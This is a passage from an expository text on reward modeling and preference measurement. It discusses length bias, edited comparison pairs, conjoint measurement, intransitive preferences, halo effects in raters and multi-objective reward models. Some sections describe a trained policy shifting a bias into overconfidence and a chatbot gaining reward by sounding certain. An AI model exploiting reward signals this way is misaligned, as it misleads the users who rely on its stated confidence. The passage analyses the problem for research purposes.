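Subtracting a length penalty from the reward is simpler, but it leaves the other weights as uncertain as before. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning with and without such a penalty, using four random seeds per setting. With the largest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on the open-ended questions of TriviaQA fell from 0.56 to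 0.41. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. One reason may be that hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed test set can't guarantee that such a correction will work. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test data but different starting policies. After optimisation, the correction succeeds in one case, shifts the bias to another quality in two others, and overcorrects in the fourth. Even the true reward of every test response wouldn't distinguish the four cases. The researchers recommend optimising a policy against the corrected reward and measuring other qualities of its answers, such as confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published works on bias correction they surveyed reported enough to show that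 a bias had been removed rather than shifted.

### Edited pairs

A more direct remedy is to create the missing variation. An editor or a language model changes one quality of an answer and keeps the rest the same, and raters compare the two versions. In the example, pairs that differ only in length would identify $w_2$, and the ordinary pairs would then identify $w_1$.

An edit that seems to change one quality often changes others. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to rewrite texts so that only one attribute changed, and found that it also corrected typing errors. In one test, they added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite them to begin with a consonant. One review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6 because GPT-4o had also corrected the spelling, though comparing these two versions alone would suggest that opening vowels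 lower the reward. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to restore the vowel, the spelling stayed correct and the reward stayed at −5.6.

Reber and colleagues therefore compare the first rewrite with the second and leave out the original. Their proof that this works assumes that the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and that their effect on the reward simply adds to that of the intended change. The first assumption is plausible for changes in spelling. It fails if making an answer warmer adds words and making it curter removes them, because the two rewrites then differ in length as well as warmth.

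With this method, the estimated effect of length on several leading reward models was much smaller than in a simple comparison of long and short responses. Reber and colleagues conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. The RM-Bench results are stronger evidence of a bias because they compare the same responses in different styles. However, some of those comparisons set a rewritten response against an original, so they may also include side effects of the rewriting. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) instead compares two rewrites with the same content but different lengths, and reports that its own regularised reward models favour neither the longer nor the shorter one.

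An edit that changes more than the intended criterion is still useful if it breaks the collinearity and the developer measures its side effects. Suppose that correcting a mistake raises accuracy by 1 but also adds an explanation that raises length by 0.5. If ordinary pairs give $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ and the edited pairs give $w_1 + 0.5w_2 = 0.8$, the weights are 0.6 on accuracy and 0.4 on length. A developer who overlooks the extra length would read the second equation as $w_1 = 0.8$ and conclude that the weight on length is 0.2.

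### Ties that nobody judged

Some methods skip the raters for the edited pairs and treat the two versions as equally good. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) adds such ties to the training data and labels one version at random as the winner. It builds on earlier theory showing that a model can keep relying on a spurious feature even with unlimited data from the same distribution. This can happen even if the differences within pairs span all dimensions, provided that choices don't follow the model exactly. For example, if the model measures accuracy imperfectly, length may still serve as a second, partial measure of it.

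In one test, a small Llama model learned to recommend hotels from pairs in which the better hotel also tended to look better on seven irrelevant fields, such as the age of the building. The researchers added ties, each pairing a preferred hotel with a copy that had different values in those fields. When they reversed the correlation, accuracy was 74.6 per cent with 500 randomly chosen ties and 92.1 per cent with the 500 ties on which the original model's scores for the two versions differed most. In a similar test in which the safer answer usually contained more emojis, the figures were 59.3 and 68.4 per cent.

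In these tests, the researchers had decided in advance which features were irrelevant. With real raters, recording a tie between two answers that differ only in length forces the weight on length to zero, even though the original labels did not determine that weight. Raters with weights (0.5, 0.5) would choose the longer answer 62 per cent of the time if its advantage were 1 unit, and they may have good reasons, such as wanting an explanation. Asking people to compare the edited answers would reveal that preference.

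### Choosing which pairs to compare

Active selection means choosing each new pair so that its label gives the developer as much information as possible. Ge and colleagues show that this can require few labels when there is no noise. Suppose two weights are non-negative and add up to 1. A pair with differences $(1-t, -t)$ has a total weighted difference of $w_1 - t$, so the choice shows whether $w_1$ is above or below $t$. Each question can therefore halve the range of possible weights, and ten questions locate $w_1$ to within about 0.001. For $K$ weights and a permitted error of $\varepsilon$, the number of questions grows roughly as $K\log(\sqrt{K}/\varepsilon)$. In their counterexample, where one option is better on every criterion, no number of passively collected labels would help.

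When choices are noisy, their method repeats each question many times and takes the majority answer. The number of answers needed grows quickly as $t$ approaches the true weight $w_1$. If $t$ is 0.01 away and the noise is logistic with scale 1, the majority is only 50.25 per cent, and it takes about 160,000 answers to put that share two standard errors from one half. A developer who trusts the logistic model can learn more from the same number of answers by using the size of the majority. If the two weights are similar, 2,500 labels on pairs with differences (1, −1) are enough to estimate $w_1 - w_2$ with a standard error of 0.04.

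The method also requires the developer to produce responses with any chosen utility on each criterion, which is easier for hotel listings than for text. A language model can write a long, wrong answer and a short, correct one, but it may not be able to change warmth alone. Active selection can also separate only the criteria that the developer has thought to vary. If confident wording always accompanies accuracy in the chosen pairs, raters' weights on the two will be as hard to separate as their weights on accuracy and length were in the original data.

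## Labels and designs that make criteria and weights identifiable

Accuracy and warmth are hard to separate partly because nobody has measured them. A car buyer's preferences are easier to study because a researcher can look up each car's price and range, and only has to learn how much the buyer values each level. The theory of additive conjoint measurement gives conditions under which the buyer's choices reveal those values. Gérard Debreu published it in 1960 in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, and Duncan Luce and John Tukey independently found an algebraic version in 1964. According to the survey *Representational Measurement Theory*, their work did more than any other to persuade psychologists that they could measure things that can't be laid end to end like rods.

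### Conjoint measurement

Describe each option by its levels on two attributes, such as $(p, x)$ for a car with range $p$ and price $x$. The buyer's preferences must put all options in a consistent order and satisfy two main conditions:

- **Independence.** If $(p,x)$ is at least as good as $(q,x)$, then $(p,y)$ is at least as good as $(q,y)$ for every other price $y$, and the same holds with the attributes exchanged.
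- **The Thomsen condition.** If $(p,z)$ is exactly as good as $(r,y)$, and $(r,x)$ exactly as good as $(q,z)$, then $(p,x)$ is exactly as good as $(q,y)$.

In a weighted sum, adding the two equalities in the Thomsen condition cancels $r$ and $z$. The theory also requires finely spaced levels and an Archimedean condition, which rules out differences on one attribute that are too large for any number of steps on the other to offset. With three or more attributes, the Thomsen condition follows from a suitably general form of independence.

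If the conditions hold, there are functions $f$ and $g$ such that the buyer always prefers the option with the larger $f(\text{range}) + g(\text{price})$. The only other functions of this kind that fit are

$$\tilde f = cf + d_1, \qquad \tilde g = cg + d_2,$$

with the same positive $c$ in both. Each attribute therefore has its own free origin, but they share a unit. Rotation is impossible because $f$ may depend only on range and $g$ only on price. In the notation for raters, $f$ is the product $w_{i1}u_1$. Splitting it into a weight and a criterion utility still requires a unit for $u_1$.

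A researcher can build these scales from questions about indifference. Suppose a buyer finds a car with a range of 200 km at €30,000 and one with 400 km at €34,000 equally good. The researcher then asks what price would make the 400 km car as good as a 200 km car at €34,000. If she answers €37,000, the steps from €30,000 to €34,000 and from €34,000 to €37,000 are equally large to her, because each offsets the same gain in range. Further questions of this kind divide the whole price scale into equal steps of utility.

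Preferences identify weights less precisely when attributes have only a few levels. If price and range have two levels each and the buyer prefers the expensive long-range car to the cheap short-range one, the gain in range is worth more to the buyer than the saving, but it could be worth 1.1 times as much or 100 times. *Unique finite conjoint measurement* studies when finitely many levels are enough to fix the scales.

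Known attributes can even make it possible to tell apart two people who answer anonymously. *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues, 2026) considers two buyers who both answer each indifference question, without a record of who gave which answer. In its example, one buyer is indifferent between a 200 km car at €30,000 and a 400 km car at €34,000, and the other would accept €43,000 for the 400 km car. The extra range is therefore worth €4,000 to one and €13,000 to the other. Suppose that going from 400 to 500 km is worth €2,000 to one buyer and €6,000 to the other, and that a euro is always worth the same to each. A question about going from 200 to 500 km then shows which answers came from the same buyer. The buyers will name €6,000 and €19,000 if the same person values both gains more, and €10,000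 and €15,000 otherwise.

Auriau and colleagues prove that finitely many questions are enough if each attribute's value function is piecewise linear with known breakpoints. They also assume that the answers contain no errors and that both buyers agree on which direction of each attribute is better. The second assumption excludes raters with opposite preferences, whose labels cancelled out when pooled.

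### Testing the weighted sum

Testing the conditions can also rule out a weighted sum. A reader who prefers long answers when they are accurate but short ones when they are inaccurate violates independence, so no weights on accuracy and length can represent her preferences.

A rater's preferences can satisfy independence without following a weighted sum. Suppose accuracy and warmth each have three levels, 0 to 2, and (2, 1) means accuracy 2 and warmth 1. A rater always prefers more of each, and also prefers (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (2, 1) to (1, 2). If she follows a weighted sum, the first preference means that raising accuracy from 0 to 1 adds more to the sum than raising warmth from 0 to 1, and the second means the same for raising each from 1 to 2. Raising accuracy from 0 to 2 must then add more than raising warmth from 0 to 2, so she must prefer (2, 0) to (0, 2). If she prefers (0, 2), no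 weighted sum fits her preferences.

Passing such tests shows only that some rescaling makes the preferences additive. For example, a rater whose utility is accuracy times warmth ranks answers exactly as if she added the logarithms of the two, provided both are positive. Choice probabilities allow a stricter test if the noise is logistic with a constant size. If utility is a weighted sum, an answer with accuracy 2 beats an equally warm answer with accuracy 1 at the same rate, whatever their warmth. If utility is accuracy times warmth and the noise has size 1, the more accurate answer wins 73 per cent of the time when both answers have warmth 1 and 95 per cent when both have warmth 3.

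To run these tests on chatbot answers, a developer needs answers at known levels of each criterion, which are harder to find than cars with a given range.

### Vetoes and thresholds

A rater who treats safety as a veto may reject all unsafe answers alike and consider accuracy only among the safe ones. Her weight on accuracy then depends on safety, which violates the model's independence assumption. A single fitted weight would understate how much accuracy matters to her among safe answers and overstate it among unsafe ones.

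Or she may always choose the safer answer and use warmth only to break ties. This is a lexicographic rule, named after the way a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second. It violates the Archimedean condition, but a finite set of answers may not reveal this. If safety is 0 or 1 and warmth runs from 0 to 10, the score

$$11 \times \text{safety} + \text{warmth}$$

puts all answers in the right order. Training on this score could still produce an unsafe answer with warmth 12, which would beat a safe answer with warmth 0. A logistic model has a further difficulty, because the rater always chooses the safer answer and the estimated safety weight grows without limit, like the worth of the unbeaten tennis player.

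Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, studied a variant that makes preferences go in circles. An employer cares most about intelligence but knows that the test scores are unreliable, so he ignores small differences and then chooses the more experienced applicant. Applied to answers, with safety in place of intelligence, the rule might work on these three:

| Answer | Safety | Warmth |
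|---|---|---|
| *a* | 2 | 6 |
| *b* | 3 | 4 |
| *c* | 4 | 2 |

A rater who ignores safety differences of 1 or less prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* because the first in each pair is warmer. But she prefers *c* to *a* because *c* is safer by 2. No utility function can represent this cycle, which comes from one person's rule rather than from pooling several groups.

Tversky tried to produce such cycles with five gambles, from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. From 18 students in a preliminary session, he selected eight whose choices suggested the pattern. Each then compared every pair 20 times over five weeks. By Tversky's test, five of the eight were significantly intransitive. One student chose the larger prize in 75 to 85 per cent of the choices between neighbouring gambles, but the better chance in 85 per cent of the choices between the two extremes.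 Another student described following almost exactly this rule but, when asked, didn't think it could lead to intransitive choices.

Researchers still dispute this evidence. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, recount that in 1985 Iverson and Falmagne found an error in Tversky's test and, after correcting it, could reject transitivity for only one of the eight. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that unambiguous evidence of intransitivity is lacking. One reason is that a person's ranking may change between occasions, which can produce circular majorities just as pooling different raters can.

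Ranyard and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data and four replications. A model that predicts intransitivity fitted best for two thirds of the participants for whom their models made predictions. But people can be intransitive even if they take small differences into account. In an additive difference model, a person weighs every difference, though perhaps not in proportion to its size. If a safety difference of $d$ counts as $1.5d^2$ and a warmth difference of $d$ counts as $d$, preferences among the three answers above again form a cycle. For about a fifth of all participants, an additive difference model did significantly better than one with a threshold. Birnbaum (2010) also found that few people's risky choices fitted any rule with such a threshold. All of these were choices between gambles, so a developer would have to test separately whether people treat safety in chatbot answers as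 a veto.

Labels can show how raters treat a helpful but unsafe answer, but they can't settle whether a chatbot should treat safety as a veto. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, argue that a single score is justified only if the objectives are measurable, comparable, stable across contexts and legitimately tradeable. In their view, a helpful answer that violates someone's privacy fails the last condition, because helpfulness shouldn't offset the violation. To enforce a veto, a developer also has to decide which answers are unsafe. Comparisons don't provide this boundary, so finding it takes an absolute question of the kind discussed earlier.

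### A negotiation with known payoffs

When an experimenter sets the criterion utilities, only the weights remain to be estimated. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Negotiation Traits with Collaborative Choice Data*, use a design of this kind to measure how strongly people influence a group. Teams of four discuss a decision in a chat and try to agree on one of five options, while each member tries to maximise their own points. In one item, the options pay:

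| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Option 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0 | 75 | 100 | 25 | 50 |
| Member 2 | 75 | 0 | 25 | 100 | 50 |
| Member 3 | 25 | 100 | 75 | 0 | 50 |
| Member 4 | 100 | 25 | 0 | 75 | 50 |

The weights in this model belong to people and not to criteria, but the equation is the familiar weighted sum. If $S_m(o)$ is member $m$'s payoff from option $o$, divided by the item's maximum, and $\theta_m$ is that member's influence, the team's utility for the option is

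$$U(o) = \beta \sum_{m=1}^{4} \theta_m S_m(o),$$

and the team chooses it with probability proportional to $e^{U(o)}$. With influences of 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4 and $\beta = 2$, the team chooses option 3, the first member's favourite, with probability 0.44 and option 1 with probability 0.06. The model also allows a member to submit a choice based only on their own payoffs.

An item can leave some weights unidentified even when its payoffs are known. All five options above give the team 200 points in total, so adding the same amount to everyone's influence raises all five utilities equally and leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Such an item shows only how the members' influence compares, just as an equally keyed block with equal loadings shows only how traits compare. Other items have options with different totals, which can provide some information about the overall level of influence.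 Team membership also has to vary, because the model can't separate a person's influence from the team's habits if the same four people stay together throughout. The experimenters therefore reassigned people between the two tasks.

In simulations, estimated and true influence correlated above 0.80 even with ten items, the number each participant in the real study answered if they completed both tasks. The real study had 1,203 participants. The researchers held out some teams' answers on the second task. The model correctly predicted 40.8 per cent of these choices, or 42.0 per cent when it also used information about the chats, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing.

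That comparison may overstate how useful the estimated weights are. In one of the second task's five items, option 4 gives all four members their maximum. A model without personal weights would predict this choice, and if nearly everyone made it, guessing on the other four items would bring the total to about 36 per cent. The fitted model's predicted scores on the second task correlated 0.32 with the actual scores, barely higher than the 0.30 correlation for people's scores on the first task. Knowing the payoffs makes influence identifiable, but ten choices per person provide little information about it.

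### What per-criterion labels add

Nobody can assign payoffs to accuracy and warmth in ordinary answers, but a developer can ask raters about each criterion separately. Let $v_k$ be the size of the noise in their judgements of criterion $k$. The share of raters who call *a* better on that criterion is then

$$P_k(a \text{ over } b) = F(\delta_k), \qquad \delta_k = \frac{u_k(a) - u_k(b)}{v_k}.$$

Unlimited labels determine $\delta_k$ for every compared pair, and so fix each criterion's utility up to the usual free origins, in units of the noise in judgements of that criterion. The criteria can no longer be rotated, because replacing accuracy with a mixture of accuracy and warmth would change the predicted accuracy labels.

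The weights $w_{ik}$ don't appear in this formula. A rater who cares only about accuracy and one who cares only about warmth can give identical per-criterion labels, so no number of such labels reveals a trade-off. For that, the developer needs holistic labels. With noise of size $s_i$ in rater $i$'s overall judgement,

$$P_i(a \text{ over } b) = F\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \omega_{ik}\,\delta_k\right), \qquad \omega_{ik} = \frac{w_{ik}\,v_k}{s_i}.$$

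The per-criterion labels supply the differences $\delta_k$ between the two answers, and $K$ pairs with linearly independent differences then determine the rater's weights $\omega_{ik}$. Pairs in which the criteria conflict are especially useful, because when one answer is better on every criterion, any positive weights predict that it will usually be chosen. But if a rater is equally likely to choose an accurate, curt answer or a less accurate, friendly one, the weighted advantage in accuracy must exactly offset the weighted disadvantage in warmth, whatever the shape of $F$.

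Suppose 88 per cent of judges call the curt answer about rice more accurate and 12 per cent call it warmer. With a logistic $F$, the differences are (2, −2). In a second pair, 73 per cent call the first answer more accurate and 73 per cent call it warmer, so the differences are (1, 1). A rater picks the first answer in 73 per cent of her choices on the first pair and 82 per cent on the second. This gives

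$$2\omega_1 - 2\omega_2 = 1, \qquad \omega_1 + \omega_2 = 1.5,$$

and therefore weights of 1 on accuracy and 0.5 on warmth. It seems that accuracy counts twice as much as warmth.

Now suppose a different panel judges accuracy in a hurry and with twice as much noise:

| | Careful panel | Hurried panel |
|---|---|---|
| Share calling the curt answer more accurate | 88% | 73% |
| Differences in the first pair | (2, −2) | (1, −2) |
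| Differences in the second pair | (1, 1) | (0.5, 1) |
| Rater's weights | (1, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) |
| Her predicted choice of the first answer in each pair | 73%, 82% | 73%, 82% |

Accuracy now seems to count four times as much as warmth, although the rater hasn't changed and both descriptions predict the same choices on every pair. The ratio of her weights depends on how carefully other people judged accuracy. Statements about particular answers don't have this problem. In both columns, accuracy adds 2 to the curt answer's advantage and warmth subtracts 1, so accuracy counted twice as much as warmth in her judgement of this pair.

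The derivation assumes that $v_k$ is the same for every pair. If medical claims are harder to check than claims about rice, a unit of accuracy means something different in the two topics. The derivation also assumes that the developer has named every criterion that matters. The developer can test this with pairs that tie on all the named criteria, since raters should split evenly on them. If raters consistently prefer one answer, they care about something the developer hasn't measured.

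### Can raters judge one criterion at a time?

Per-criterion labels rule out rotation only if raters answer the question they were asked. A halo effect, in which an impression of one quality or of the whole influences the judgement of another quality, can violate this condition. Suppose raters mistake an assertive tone for accuracy, so their accuracy labels depend on $u_1 + 0.5u_2$, where $u_1$ is accuracy and $u_2$ is assertiveness. An answer that is worse by 2 on accuracy but better by 5 on assertiveness then has a measured accuracy advantage of 0.5, and 62 per cent of raters call it more accurate.

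Holistic labels may not expose the mistake. If raters also make it in their overall judgements, the fitted model gives all the weight to measured accuracy and none to assertiveness. The raters then appear to want only accuracy, but a chatbot trained on their labels can gain by sounding certain. If they instead check the facts before giving an overall preference, the model fits just as well with a negative weight on assertiveness, and they appear to dislike a tone that doesn't matter to them. In both cases, the raters have mixed the two criteria in their perception, and the holistic labels can't separate them.

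Correlated scores don't prove a halo effect, because good answers are often good in several ways. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tries to separate halo effects from real differences in ability in the scores that language models and trained human raters gave to essays. The raw correlations between traits were high, from 0.48 to 0.79 for the models and from 0.54 to 0.74 for the human raters, but they mostly reflected real differences in ability. The researchers therefore looked at correlations between residuals, the parts of the scores that a statistical model of the ratings doesn't predict. These averaged 0.26 for the language models and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

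Even this measure depends heavily on how the rating model is calibrated. For the same human raters, it was between 0.00 and 0.26 when the researchers calibrated the model on humans alone, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when they calibrated it on humans and language models together. They conclude that comparisons of halo between studies with different calibrations are uninterpretable, including their own preregistered comparison.

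An experiment avoids some of this difficulty by changing one thing and keeping the rest the same. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) had language models rate business models described as backed by Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or an unknown person. The famous names shifted the ratings by 12 to 13 percentage points. The researchers call this a halo effect, although an experienced investor's support could be real evidence that a business model is good. The result also doesn't show how much human raters would shift, because the annotators were language models.

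A developer could test for the effect of assertiveness with pairs edited to state the same facts, once confidently and once hesitantly. If only the tone differs, raters who judge only accuracy should split evenly. In the example above, 62 per cent would call the confident version more accurate if it were higher by 1 on assertiveness. The developer could then subtract this effect from the accuracy scores, or have raters look up the facts first. Without such a test, an "accuracy" label may be no easier to interpret than a hidden feature with the same name.

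### Reward models with several scores

Some reward models now use separate labels for several criteria. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains one network with two outputs. One is an ordinary scalar score learned from holistic labels. The other is a list of scores for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, learned from human ratings in the HelpSteer2 dataset. The two outputs share the same internal features, so the labels used to train one can also affect the other.

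The tests of SMORM used a small Gemma model and prompts from a different source than the training data. A larger reward model measured the quality of the answers, which were either selected from samples or produced after further training. As optimisation went on, SMORM's answers improved more than those chosen with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model or several other methods. Surprisingly, SMORM's scalar output alone did about as well as an average of all its scores. Averaging the scores of two separately trained networks worked less well, and in best-of-*n* selection it did worse than the ordinary model, because the attribute model was weak.

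These results suggest that attribute ratings can make a scalar reward more robust, but not that each attribute score measures the attribute it is named for. The larger reward model is also a scalar model of human preferences, so better prediction of overall preference improves the test result. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a higher scalar score guarantees a higher lower bound on the average attribute score. The average can still fall, and it can be high even when the score for correctness is low.

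HelpSteer2 defines the attributes, and SMORM weights them equally by taking a plain average. One point of verbosity then counts as much as one point of correctness, and if a higher verbosity score means a longer answer, the average rewards length. Equal weights aren't neutral, since measuring correctness on a scale with twice as many points would double its influence. A developer could instead estimate the weights from the training data, because every rated answer in it also appears in the holistic pairs. Fitting the overall choices to differences in the attribute ratings would show what trade-offs the raters made when choosing, provided the ratings have little halo and cover what mattered to those raters.

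With separate scores, the hospital that wants accuracy to count three times as much can also recalculate the total using that weight. A rubric, which lists criteria and the points for each, works the same way. Its author sets the trade-off by assigning the points, and raters or language models judge only how well an answer meets each criterion.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, train image generators on pairs of pictures that may differ in beauty and in how well they match the prompt. Ordinary DPO learns from the overall winner, even if it is the uglier picture. Their method, MCDPO, also gives the generator a record of which picture won, lost or tied on each criterion. After training, a user can ask for a picture that wins on both criteria, or emphasise one.

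The researchers report better benchmark results than earlier methods with 18 per cent of the training data for one image generator and 3 per cent for another. When they trained MCDPO only on pairs with conflicting criteria, it still did better than ordinary DPO trained on randomly chosen pairs. They regard such conflicts as a problem for ordinary DPO, which may learn from them to produce uglier pictures. But a conflict between criteria doesn't make a label wrong. If raters accept some loss of beauty for a better match, the conflicting pairs reveal how much they will accept, and a scalar model trained on enough varied pairs can learn the right total.

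The generator doesn't learn this trade-off from MCDPO's main training objective, which includes each pair twice, once in each order, with the wins and losses reversed to match. Swapping the overall winner and loser therefore only swaps the two terms and leaves their sum the same. The generator learns from the per-criterion labels what counts as more beautiful or a better match, and the user chooses through the settings how much of one to give up for the other.
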